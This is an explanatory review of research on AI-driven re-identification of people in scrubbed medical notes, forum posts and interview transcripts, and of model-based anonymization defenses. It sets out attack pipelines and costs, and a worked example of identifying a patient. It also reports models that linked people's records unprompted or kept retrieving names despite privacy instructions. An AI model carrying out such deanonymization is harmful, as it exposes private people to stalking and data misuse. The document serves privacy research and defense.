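A model can work backward along either path, using the note to infer the patient's circumstances and then using those to infer the details that the scrubber removed. In the pilot's case, it can infer her age from the hot flashes (the medical path) and her home area from "wicked tired" (the other path).

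To see how much each path reveals, the researchers trained models to predict which New York borough a patient lived in, or whether she lived outside the city. They report AUC on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Text given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 50.00 |
| Diagnosis only | 58.57 |
| Scrubbed note | 78.35 |
| Original note | 82.78 |

Scrubbing lowered the model's score by only 4.43 points, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from text that hospitals consider safe to share. Another explanation is that the original notes seldom stated where the patient lived, so scrubbing had little to remove. A home address would reveal the borough, so a score of only 82.78 suggests that most of the original notes didn't contain one.

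The researchers also attribute most of the leakage to nonmedical details, because the scrubbed note scored about 20 points higher than the diagnosis alone. But a full note also contains much more medical information than a diagnosis, and it may contain identifiers that Philter missed or signs of which of the system's three sites treated the patient. The diagnosis-only result is the clearest evidence that models can infer removed details from medical information, and it is only modestly better than chance.

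### From six guesses to one patient

For the full attack, the researchers trained a separate copy of BERT to predict each of six attributes:

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Sex | 2 |
| Borough, or outside the city | 6 |
| Year of the note | 10 |
| Month of the note | 12 |
| Income of the home area (low or high) | 2 |
| Insurance (public or private) | 2 |

These values make 5,760 possible combinations. The models learned from 80% of the patients, and the researchers ran the attack on a separate 10%, about 17,000 people. For each note, the attacker picks at random from everyone in a patient database who matches the predictions. He can also keep several guesses for an attribute, such as both Brooklyn and Queens. That makes the group more likely to include the right patient, but it also makes the group larger. His chance of success is

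P(right patient) = P(group includes the patient) × 1 / (group size)

If the group contains 30 people and includes the patient 10% of the time, the chance of identifying the patient by picking one person at random is about 0.33%. The researchers tried every possible number of guesses for each attribute, and the highest chance they found was 0.34%. An attacker who always guessed the most common values would have a chance of at most 0.0091%, about 37 times lower.

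The attack did not require a powerful model. This version of BERT has only 110 million parameters, and it beat random guessing on every attribute after training on 1,000 notes. It is harder to get notes from patients whose details the attacker already knows. Jiang and colleagues respond that attackers can use voter lists and stolen data. Stolen hospital records could serve for training, but voter lists contain no medical notes, so they would help only with the matching. The Reddit tests suggest that a large model might not need labeled notes at all.

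The 37-fold improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because Safe Harbor lets hospitals keep a patient's sex and the year of treatment in the record. The paper doesn't report whether Philter left them in. If it did, the model was partly reading those attributes instead of inferring them, which may be why it got the sex right more than 99.7% of the time.

How much an attacker gains from sex and year depends on the size of the candidate database, which the paper doesn't give. The 0.0091% baseline allows a rough estimate. If an attacker makes the same guess for every patient, the chance that the group matching the guess includes the patient is the group's size divided by the size of the database. The chance of then picking the patient from that group is 1 divided by the group's size, so the overall chance is 1 divided by the size of the database. A baseline of 0.0091% therefore implies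 about 11,000 candidates, which is much closer to the 17,000 test patients than to the full 170,283. The estimate doesn't match 17,000 exactly, perhaps because the researchers multiplied the success rates for the six attributes as if they were independent.

Sex and year divide the 17,000 candidates into 20 groups. An attacker who knew only those two facts and picked at random from the right group would succeed 20 times in 17,000, or about 0.12% of the time. On this estimate, the attack using the model was about three times as successful as one using only sex and year, which Safe Harbor allows.

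### Why the rate would fall in a larger database

Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% risk to the 278 million Americans who live in urban areas and conclude that accepting it would expose more than 800,000 people. That calculation doesn't work if the attacker searches one national database, because the same six predictions would match far more people there and a random pick from the matches would be much less likely to be right.

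In a pool of 17,000, a rate of 0.34% means about 58 correct picks. A database of 278 million would have about 16,000 times as many patients to attack, but each group would also be about 16,000 times as large, so the expected number of correct picks would still be about 58. To reach 800,000 correct picks, the attacker would need a separate list of about 17,000 candidates for each patient that included the patient. A list of everyone treated at the patient's hospital might work, if the attacker knew which hospital it was.

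Even in the small pool, the attacker would have about 58 correct names among some 17,000 and no way to tell which ones they were.

The researchers call 0.34% a conservative lower bound, because a real attacker could narrow the group with social media or a web search. A better model could also raise the rate. Someone who knew all six attributes exactly could name up to 5,760 of the 17,000 patients, or 34%, but many notes may give no clue to the month or the patient's insurance.

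But 0.34% isn't a lower bound, because two of the study's assumptions make the attack easier. The database includes every patient, and the training notes come from the same hospital as the notes under attack. An attacker with an incomplete patient list or with training notes from another hospital could do worse.

Their argument about outside information is strongest for patients with unusual stories. Predictions of the harbor pilot's home area, income and insurance would leave her in a group with many other women. Picking at random from that group would mean ignoring the most revealing details in her note, her job and the crane accident, which few, if any, of the other women would share.

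## How models match clues to a named person

Language models can now search the web or a database of candidates for named people who match distinctive details in a record, such as the harbor pilot's job and her crane accident. In the most favorable test, they named two-thirds of the people for a few dollars each. They did much worse when the text contained few distinctive details. If most of the people in the records have no match, most of the names the models produce can be wrong.

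### The four stages

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, divide deanonymization into four stages, modeled on Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix ratings. Their program compares one target profile with a pool of candidate profiles. It either picks one candidate as the same person or gives no answer.

| Stage | Netflix attack | Attack with language models |
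|---|---|---|
| Extract | Not needed, because the data was already a table of films, ratings and dates | A model turns a person's posts into a short profile |
| Search | A formula scores every record, with rare films counting more | A program finds the profiles closest in meaning |
| Reason | None; the top-scoring record is the only candidate | A model reads a shortlist and picks one candidate or none |
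| Calibrate | Accept the match if it beats the runner-up by a set margin | Accept the match if a confidence score is high enough |

Extraction exposes free text to this kind of attack. A forum user may mention her job once in hundreds of comments, and no table lists it. A language model can read all the comments and write down the details that could identify her. From the pilot's scrubbed note, it might produce "woman, about 50, harbor pilot, New England, Fabry disease, crane accident in 2025".

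For the search, another model converts each profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program compares two embeddings a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the profiles are. "Harbor pilot" and "guides ships into port" have no words in common, but their embeddings should be close. By contrast, the Netflix program could compare only films that appeared in both records. Comparing lists of numbers takes little computation, so it can be done for tens of thousands of candidates.

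The closest profile often belongs to the wrong person. In one test, the right person was among the 15 closest candidates for about 80% of targets, but was not reliably the closest. A language model therefore reads the shortlist. It might notice that one candidate retired from piloting in 2019, which rules her out as the patient even though the rest of her profile fits. To keep costs down, some tests used a cheap model to choose from 100 candidates and a more capable one to check its choice.

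Attackers use calibration to decide which matches to believe. Usually the model gives each match a confidence score, and the program drops matches that score below a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer names, but a larger share of them are correct. In one experiment, researchers instead ran a tournament in which a model compared two proposed matches at a time and picked the more plausible one. They used 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons to rank all the matches. This worked better than similarity scores, but it requires many targets, so it would not help an attacker looking for one patient.

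### Naming Hacker News users

The test closest to naming someone from a scrubbed record used the open web instead of a fixed pool of candidates. Lermen and colleagues selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, whose public bios linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, account handles, personal web addresses and anything else that directly identified the user. A search agent then tried to identify each user.

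The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%). It gave 25 wrong names, for a precision of 90%, and no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name. On two smaller sets of Reddit users (academics and people discussing their careers), recall was 25% to 52% and precision was 72% to 90%.

These users were easier to find than most. The researchers could check an answer only if they knew who the user was, so they picked people who had linked their account to a professional profile. Such people have little to hide and have probably written freely about their employers and projects. The scrubbing also left in institutions and the names of people connected with the user, whereas Safe Harbor requires a hospital to remove the names of a patient's relatives and employers. Each summary drew on a user's whole posting history, which usually contains far more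 than one medical note.

The researchers accept that recall would be lower for ordinary pseudonymous accounts. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same, because a well-calibrated attacker would decline to answer more often. Even if they are right, precision would fall. The agent correctly named 67% of users and named the wrong person for 7.4%. If it correctly named only 10% and the rate of wrong guesses stayed the same, its precision would be 57%.

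It is also hard to tell how much the language model contributed to the success, because the agent relied on commercial search systems whose workings are hidden.

### One account among 89,000

To get more control, the researchers worked in the opposite direction, starting with 987 named LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They first removed direct identifiers from the bios. A stalker who knows a woman's name and wants to find her pseudonymous posts would face the same task.

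| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix method, adapted to careers | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search, then a model's choice and check | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The reasoning stage made the most difference where the attacker could least afford mistakes. At 99% precision, it raised recall tenfold.

The comparison with the Netflix method is less informative. That method was built for film ratings, and the researchers had to adapt it by describing each person with 332 fixed attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers. Forum comments mention these only occasionally, so the adapted method was likely to do poorly however good the original formula was.

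The 45.1% recall is also somewhat unstable. It represents about 445 correct matches, and 99% precision allows only four wrong ones, so a few errors can shift the threshold substantially. When the researchers tested different pool sizes, recall at 99% precision was 33.0% among 89,000 candidates.

The attack's recall falls slowly as the pool of candidates grows. At 90% precision, it fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers extended the trend and estimated recall of about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, although the second estimate is for a pool more than 1,000 times larger than any they tested. A slow decline is plausible for people with long careers, because hardly anyone shares another person's three employers, university and unusual hobby, even in a pool so big that nearly everyone shares a birth date and sex with somebody else.

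### Film fans

The attack was much weaker when opinions about films were the only clues. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in 2024 in the site's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They split each user's posts into two profiles, one from the main forum and one from the smaller forums, then tried to match them.

The attack rejoined 8.5% of users at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99% precision. The Netflix method rejoined none at 99%. This comparison is fairer than the one with careers because both methods started from the same list of films, estimated ratings and dates.

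Most users had mentioned few films in both places, and nearly half had mentioned just one. At 90% precision, the attack's recall was 3.1% for users with one shared film and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

Even 48.1% is far below the 99% that Narayanan and Shmatikov reached with eight ratings, but their clues came from Netflix's own file. On Reddit, a model had to estimate the rating from the tone of a comment, and a user might discuss the same film in two forums months apart.

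People who write about their whole lives are easier to match. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later set, leaving out the year in between, and looked for 5,000 users among 10,000 candidates. The attack matched about a third of them at 99% precision. The model could use jobs, places and habits mentioned in hundreds of comments. But both sets came from the same account, and a person who opens a second account to stay anonymous may be more careful there.

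A short hospital note is probably closer to the case of the film fans who shared one title than to that of these users, unless it contains a detail as rare as the pilot's accident.

### When most targets have no match

Every target in those pool tests had a match in the pool, but a real attacker can't count on that. Many patients have never posted anything about their work or health, so any match an attack returns for them will be wrong.

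Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Let π be the share of targets who have a match in the pool. Three error and success rates then determine precision:

- T, the share of matchable targets that the attack matches correctly (its recall)
- M, the share of matchable targets that it matches to the wrong person
- F, the share of targets with no match for whom it names somebody anyway

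precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Suppose that T is 0.5 and that M and F are both 0.02, which would be a very good attack. With 10,000 targets, it produces these results:

| | Half have a match | 1% have a match |
|---|---|---|
| Targets with a match | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct names | 2,500 | 50 |
| Wrong names, although a match existed | 100 | 2 |
| Wrong names, no match existed | 100 | 198 |
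| Precision | 93% | 20% |

The attack is the same in both columns and finds half of the people it could find, but in the last column their names are mixed with four times as many wrong ones.

An attacker can lower F by raising the confidence threshold, but this also reduces recall somewhat. The researchers tried this on the Reddit comments split by time, with 5,000 extra targets who had no match. They report that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the attack would find at least 9% of the people who had a match, at 90% precision.

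That result calls for caution. To keep 90% precision when matches are so rare, the attack can make only about one false match per million unmatchable targets, a rate too low to measure with 5,000 of them. A single false match among the 5,000 would have pushed the estimated precision below 5%, so there must have been none at the strictest threshold. Zero out of 5,000 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 in 10,000, which would give the attacker more than 60 wrong names for every correct one. The researchers note that the measure varies a lot when matches are rare.

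The experiment supports the claim that a minority of people stand out so strongly that their matches still pass a strict threshold. The harbor pilot would probably be one of them.

### Three attacks on the same interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people how they use AI at work. The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Anthropic had redacted details that could identify them. Several groups of researchers have since tried to name the participants, so their attacks can be compared on the same real release, which is rarely possible.

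Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made the first attempt. Li took 24 transcripts that mentioned specific research projects and identified six of the scientists by finding their published papers (Wen and Li, 2026, *AGENTDOXX*). Lermen and colleagues then tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of these to be correct and found that the other two did not fit the transcript. In October 2026, Wen and Li reported on all 1,250 transcripts.

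| Attack | Transcripts | People named | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned specific projects | 6 | 25% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 27% |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% |

The two earlier groups had picked the transcripts most likely to be traceable, those in which scientists described published projects that carry their names, so the drop to 3.4% doesn't mean that the attack got worse. Out of all 125 scientists, Li's rate is about 5% and Lermen and colleagues' is about 7%. Most of the 1,250 interviews were with people such as freelance artists, whose work may leave no comparable public record. Wen and Li confirmed matches for a higher share of scientists than of other workers, and for only three people in creative jobs.

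They also set a stricter standard of proof. On a first pass, their agent gave a confident answer for 124 transcripts. The answer was a person for 61 of them, a business for three, and Anthropic's own dataset, which the agent had found online, for the other 60. A second run on those 60 produced a person for 11 more. The researchers then ran the attack up to four times on each of these 72 transcripts. They kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, at least twice with high confidence. Thirty transcripts failed this test. The remaining 42, plus one the researchers found by a different kind of search, make up the 43.

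When the model confidently named someone in one run, it often did not give the same name in another. But the researchers used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and a stronger one might find more people. In the attack on 33 scientists, the 22 without a name also include some the model refused to try to name, and some of those may be easy to identify.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check any of these counts against a list of participants. Repeated runs show that an agent is consistent, but it could be consistently wrong. If the interviewee was the fourth of eight authors on the paper they describe, for example, the agent might pick the first author every time. No one can calculate recall either, because nobody knows how many participants could be identified. Wen and Li told Anthropic what they had found and withheld the names, partly because a wrong match could harm someone who never took part. Because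 they couldn't check their matches, they also built a set of synthetic interviews about people whose identities they knew.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also tried to re-identify the scientists from their transcripts and confirmed six identities, the same number as Li. Neither team disclosed names, so they could not tell whether these were the same six people. In one case, the agent matched a scientist's statement of research philosophy, which no list of identifiers would have covered, to nearly the same words on a public profile.

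### Linking people during ordinary analysis

In all the attacks above, the goal was to identify someone. Ko and colleagues asked whether a model might identify people while doing other work, such as when an analyst gives it an anonymized file and a customer file and asks about spending habits.

They built 60 pairs of small tables. Each table had 10 records, and exactly one person appeared in both. The two tables had five columns in common, including two with distinctive details such as how often a customer had asked for refunds. The researchers then gave models one of three requests. One was an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Another asked the model to find anybody who appeared in both tables, and the last gave it a specific customer to find in the anonymous one. This is how often each model made the correct link:

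| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a specific customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

GPT-5 was nearly as capable as Claude 4.5 of finding someone when asked, but it rarely did so unasked. Tests of what a model can do are therefore a poor guide to what it will do in routine use.

However, the benchmark pushes models toward linking records. The researchers kept only tasks that need both tables. To find out whether reviewers spend more, an analyst has to work out which reviewer is which customer, so linking is arguably part of the task rather than a side effect. Each table also has only 10 records, which leaves 100 possible pairs, and the researchers had made sure that one of them stood out.

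A system prompt telling the model to protect privacy cut Claude 4.5's rate on ordinary questions from 77% to 7%, while its task score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When the request was to find a specific customer, the same instruction lowered the task score from 0.99 to 0.45. Some of that loss was probably unavoidable, because the task itself was to link a person across the tables.

Ko and colleagues also reran the Netflix attack with agents given only general instructions in plain English. From two slightly altered ratings with dates, GPT-5 picked the right record out of 1,000 in 79.2% of cases, compared with 53.3% for Claude 4.5 and 56.0% to 60.2% for the original method. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97% of the time. The original attack required a custom formula and hand-set tolerances, which an attacker no longer needs to know how to design.

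### Search histories, chat logs and court rulings

Results on other kinds of record depend heavily on how much a person revealed and how much of it is also on the web.

Ko and colleagues studied the search queries that AOL released in 2006. They excluded anyone who had searched for their own name, then chose 40 users whose searches kept returning to the same places, jobs or niche interests. An agent with web access identified 10 of the 40 well enough for the researchers to corroborate the match by hand. Typical clues were a business license, a local institution combined with an unusual pastime, or the title of a creative project. Because the researchers had selected the most promising histories, the result does not generalize to all AOL users.

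Ordinary chatbot conversations yielded less. The team started with 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, used a model to find 30 conversations that touched on private matters, and masked the direct identifiers. The agent named one person, using clues that had built up over several turns: a rough location, an institution, a research topic, and events that matched the dates in a public career history. The logs came from the researchers' own group of at most 12 users, so they could confirm that the name belonged to a member. This is one of the few matches on real, unpublished text that anyone has been able to check this way, but a single match isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

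Nyffenegger and colleagues found that language models could often re-identify people from Wikipedia text, but that even the best models struggled with anonymized court decisions, according to Lermen and colleagues. This is probably because people with Wikipedia articles have also been written about elsewhere, and a model may have seen those texts in training. Most people who go to court have no such coverage. The model that Maier and colleagues tested on court judgments had an easier task, because it chose from a shortlist.

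The protection may not extend to every case. A ruling about a much-reported trial is more like a Wikipedia article than like a ruling on an ordinary contract dispute. If a court anonymizes both rulings in the same way, it will protect the people in the contract dispute much better.

### Starting from a name

An attacker who already has a shortlist can instead start from the names and investigate each person. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an agent that compiles a dossier on a named person from sources anyone can query online (*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, December 1, 2026). These sources include paid databases and services that search past data leaks, according to Antipov's *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (December 5, 2026).

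The researchers compared the agent with three professional investigators on 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as relatives, relationships and home addresses. The investigators spent about four hours per person and answered 55% correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent matched that score for $16 and reached 78% for $70. It answered 15 questions that none of the investigators answered correctly. However, the sample was small, and the investigators had to work without interviews or visits, which are a normal part of their job.

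The team also produced dossiers on about 140 volunteers, at roughly $100 each. The 89 who read theirs in full and filled in a questionnaire rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average. They estimated that the same work would have taken a person 30 hours (median). The agent made some findings by combining scattered facts. It worked out one home address from a family's email domain, which contained the house number and an abbreviation of the street name, and it uncovered an affair from two overlapping timelines.

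Nearly every volunteer (97%) found at least one mistake. In a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% were uncertain. The agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister, and it wrongly accused someone else of exaggerating professional achievements. Readers judged that 13% of the false statements they assessed could cause serious harm, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

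In the same report, one volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting small falsehoods online, including a changed birth year and an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgments. The agent compared sources and concluded that the person was deliberately obscuring the record. Checking the girlfriend used about 5% more of its budget, and the other falsehoods had no effect. False details are easy to expose when other pages contradict them. A surrogate in a hospital note may go undetected for longer, because an outsider usually has no second copy of the note to compare it with.

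None of these volunteers was a patient in a de-identified file, so the study doesn't measure re-identification, but it shows how cheaply an attacker could gather the auxiliary information needed for a linkage attack. The names of a port's few female pilots may be on a professional association's website. The attacker could pay $16 to $100 each to have an agent investigate all of them and find out which one was in a crane accident in 2025. He would not need to find her diagnosis online, because the hospital's note already contains it.

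## Whether the model that attacks can also protect

A language model that can spot revealing details can also help to hide them. In most tests, rewriting guided by a simulated attacker has protected people better than masking names and places. But a model can be good at removing revealing details without being able to identify anyone. Even careful rewriting has left some people exposed to attackers who search the web.

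### One round of adversarial anonymization

Adversarial anonymization sets a model that guesses against a model that hides. Many current versions build on the method that Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) describe in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*. It repeats three steps:

1. The attacker, a language model, reads the text and guesses attributes such as age, sex and location, citing the words behind each guess.
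2. The rewriter, which can be the same model with different instructions, deletes, generalizes or rewords those clues and leaves the rest alone.
3. The attacker tries again on the new version, without seeing the earlier ones.

The loop ends when the guesses fail, when it reaches a set number of rounds, or when a person decides that more edits would spoil the text. One round is often too few. In an example from *AgentStealth* (2025), the rewriter changed "travelling with my husband" to "travelling with a partner". The attacker could still infer that the writer was in a relationship, and its confidence fell only after another rewrite.

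Suppose a hospital runs the loop on a sentence from the harbor pilot's note: "Patient, a harbor pilot with Fabry disease, reports hot flashes for the past year and has felt 'wicked tired' since a crane accident." The first round might go like this:

| Attacker's guess | Clue | Rewriter's edit |
|---|---|---|
| A woman of about 50 | "hot flashes" | "episodes of overheating" |
| Lives in New England | "wicked tired" | "very tired" |
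| Guides ships, earns well | "harbor pilot" | "transport worker" |

The sentence now reads: "Patient, a transport worker with Fabry disease, reports episodes of overheating for the past year and has felt very tired since a crane accident." In the second round, the attacker can infer little from it. It might infer that the patient is a man, because Fabry disease is usually more severe in men, and the loop would stop there.

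The new sentence is less useful to a doctor. Fabry disease can make people intolerant of heat, so a reader would probably attribute a symptom of menopause to the disease. The sentence also keeps the crane accident. The attacker's instructions covered age, sex, home, job and a few similar attributes, and the accident reveals little about any of them, but a search agent could still look for it in the local news.

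### How much the loop hides

Staab's team tested the loop on the comments of 426 real Reddit users. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of their personal attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure service had masked names, places and other listed details. After five rounds of the loop, it inferred 41.6%. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments without the attacker's guesses, five rounds protected users less than two rounds with them.

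The rewritten text was also easier to read than heavily masked text. In a study with 50 participants, readers gave it an average readability score of 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for Azure's version.

Some of the remaining 41.6% isn't really a leak. If a user discusses shades of lipstick, an attacker will guess that she is a woman even after the rewriter has removed every statement of her sex. The loop did best on the details that most narrow down who the user is. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city in 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after Azure's masking, but it still named the right country in 46.1%.

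However, GPT-4 served as both attacker and rewriter in the loop and as the attacker in the final test, so the text was tested against the same model that had guided its rewriting. Staab and colleagues report similar results with other models as the final attacker, but none of those models could search the web. They also acknowledge that the loop's protection is limited by the strength of the attacker inside it.

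A hospital may not want to send its notes to GPT-4. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a much smaller model, Llama-3-8B, to guess personal attributes, rewrite the text and judge the results locally. It learned from records of GPT-4o doing these tasks on comments by invented Reddit users. On comments by other invented users, GPT-4 inferred 62.5% of attributes from the original text, 39.1% after one round of anonymization by the small model and 26.3% after three.

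The extra rounds changed the text a lot, and the score for preserved meaning fell to 0.67 out of 1. In one of the paper's examples, "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" becomes "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!" The new version no longer suggests that the writer is a programmer, but it also loses the joke. Small models without such training can do worse. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that the loop can destroy a text's usefulness when it runs on smaller local models.

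### False clues and useful ones

A rewriter can add false clues instead of removing real ones. *IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) gives the rewriter a false value to suggest, such as low income for a writer with a middle income. The rewriter then changes the text until the attacker no longer guesses the true value.

On 525 invented conversations, this lowered the attacker's accuracy from 71.2% to 7.2%. Staab's loop, run with the same model, left it at 43.2%. Most of the improvement came from the false values. Adding them, with nothing else changed, lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 9.5%.

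The attacker in these tests was Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model without web search, and it also did the rewriting in the best result. When three other models did the rewriting, the attacker was right 13.5% to 15.4% of the time. Phi-3-small may be a better rewriter, or its rewrites may work especially well against its own attacks.

An accuracy of 7.2% is also suspiciously low, since a coin toss would give the right sex about half the time. An attacker who knows that the clues are always false can rule out whatever they suggest, as with the swapped pronouns in Duong and colleagues' test.

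Frikha and colleagues point out a related weakness. Someone who collects several rewritten texts by one person may notice which value never appears. They suggest drawing the replacement value at random from all possibilities, including the true one, but do not test this.

RUPTA, which Yang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024) present in *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models*, tries to hide a person's name while keeping the text useful for one particular task. A privacy evaluator reads the text and lists the 10 people it most likely describes. The privacy score p is the true name's position on that list, or 11 if the name isn't there. A utility evaluator gives a score u for how well the text still supports the task, such as working out the person's occupation. The program prefers version A to version B if

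p(A) > p(B), or p(A) = p(B) and u(A) > u(B)

It first edits until the name is no longer on the list, then tries to restore useful detail without putting the name back on it.

The researchers compared several methods on 239 celebrity biographies. The attacker was a language model that had to pick each biography's subject from a list of similar people and couldn't search the web.

| Method | Attacker picks the right person | Program recognizes the occupation |
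|---|---|---|
| Original text | 100% | 99.6% |
| Azure masking | 78.2% | 92.5% |
| IncogniText | 58.1% | 88.3% |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 52.9% | 92.0% |
| RUPTA | 52.7% | 96.0% |

RUPTA was no safer than the original loop, but it preserved more of the information it was designed to keep. IncogniText, which had easily beaten the loop in its own developers' test, did worse than the loop here. With every method, the attacker still picked the right person more than half the time, partly because it had a list to choose from and its training data probably included text about these celebrities.

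Keeping occupations recognizable would be risky for the harbor pilot, since her job is one of the best clues to her identity. A data holder who uses a method like RUPTA therefore has to choose a task that doesn't depend on the most revealing details.

### AgentDoxx: interviews with known answers

None of the attackers described so far could search the web. Wen and Li tested search agents on AgentDoxx, their set of 822 synthetic interviews about real people whose identities they knew.

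The researchers built the interviews from r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people say who they are, link to pages about themselves and invite questions. One language model extracted facts from the linked pages. Another used them to write an interview in which the person answers eight questions about using AI at work, and was instructed to describe employers and publications instead of naming them. Two more models flagged identifiers and mistakes, and people reviewed the flagged interviews. The researchers also removed all personal names. When 30 people judged a mixture of these interviews and real ones, they distinguished the two kinds 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

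The researchers then asked 15 language model configurations (each a model with particular settings) to identify the interviewees. Configurations with search could make up to 10 searches, and the researchers filtered out results from r/IAmA. An answer counted as correct if any name in it was right.

The five best configurations were correct for 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run, so an attacker doesn't depend on a company that might refuse to help.

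For six configurations, only 18% to 45% of all the names in the models' answers were correct. Among names that the model marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were correct, so an attacker could discard the rest and act on those.

Without search, three open-weight models still identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees from what they had learned in training. With search, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash often used it to check a name they had already generated. In about half of their correct answers, the name appeared in a query no later than in a search result. Taking relevant pages offline would therefore not stop all of these attacks.

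For the other cases, the hard part was finding the right page. The models identified the person 91.2% of the time once the name appeared in the search results, but even with the best configuration, the name appeared in only 53.3% of the interviews' searches.

### Why public figures are easier to find

The AgentDoxx rates are much higher than most people would face. Everyone in the test had introduced themselves in public and linked to pages about their life or work. The interviews were built from those pages, so a distinctive detail in an interview was likely to have a match online. Journalists, filmmakers, company leaders, professors and actors made up 57% of the group, and the models' training data probably included text about many of them.

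There is less public information about most patients and office workers, which helps explain why Wen and Li confirmed matches for only 3.4% of Anthropic's real interviews.

Having a record that fits only one person matters more than fame. When only high-confidence answers are counted, the average configuration identified 51% of the professors but 6% of the actors. A professor's university, research topic and publications together usually describe one person, while an actor shares each film with the rest of the cast. The actors' interviews also contained fewer of the facts from their web pages, which probably explains part of the gap. A news story about a harbor pilot's accident would make her identifiable in the same way as a professor, even if she isn't famous.

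### Defending the interviews

Wen and Li tested six defenses on 143 of the interviews with 12 of the configurations. At least one configuration had already identified each of these 143 people, which is why the starting accuracy was so high. The table shows five of the defenses, with results for an older model and a newer one from OpenAI, both with search:

| Defense | Characters changed | Average of 12 configurations | GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) | GPT-5.6 Terra, highest setting (July 2026) |
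|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 42.0% | 95.1% |
| Masking names, places and other entities | 0.42% | 62.0% | 26.6% | 79.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 18.9% | 65.0% |
| Removing passages chosen by a trained model | 2.64% | 35.1% | 11.2% | 50.3% |
| Replacing details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 15.4% | 46.2% |
| Telling the attacker to protect privacy | None | 21.6% | 38.5% | 0.0% |

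Entity masking gave little protection because the clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and the years it lasted. At least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the masked interviews. Kimi K3 alone also scored 85.3%, so if both figures are right, the other 11 configurations identified nobody that Kimi K3 missed.

False details worked better, but they stopped every attacker on only 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models detected that a false detail contradicted the rest of the interview, treated it as a transcription error and kept the right name. False details also make an interview less reliable for research, even when they change less than 1% of the text.

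The privacy instruction had the lowest average, but it is the weakest protection for a released dataset because attackers write their own instructions and can leave it out. At most, the result shows what a company could achieve by adding the instruction to its own service. Even there, the results varied widely. GPT-5.6 Terra stopped naming people at its highest setting, while Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 47.6%.

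Models that obeyed the instruction often kept searching. The interviewee's real name appeared in the search results in 76.6% of attempts without the instruction and 43.8% with it. In 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already retrieved it, and 58% still described the person in some detail. One described a research fellow in biochemical engineering and named two institutions, which would help anyone with a search engine look for the person. Gemini 3.1 Pro named no interviewee correctly, but it had retrieved the right name for 62% of the interviews.

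### Rewriting against search agents

The obvious next step is to put a search agent inside the adversarial loop, but running one in every round would be slow and expensive. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, use one only at the start. Their program, AURA, works in three stages:

1. A search agent tries to identify the person from the original text. The clues it uses become new categories to hide, such as research area or software, alongside the eight attributes in Staab's method.
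2. An ordinary adversarial loop, without search, rewrites the text to hide everything in those categories. AURA compares the result with the original to find out which passages changed, and blanks only those.
3. A model writes several sets of replacements for the blanks. AURA chooses the safest set and uses loss of meaning to break ties.

For the harbor pilot, the first stage should find the news story and add something like "workplace accidents" to the list, which nothing in the earlier example would have led the loop to add. But this search would also require typing details about a real patient into a search engine, which a hospital might not be allowed to do.

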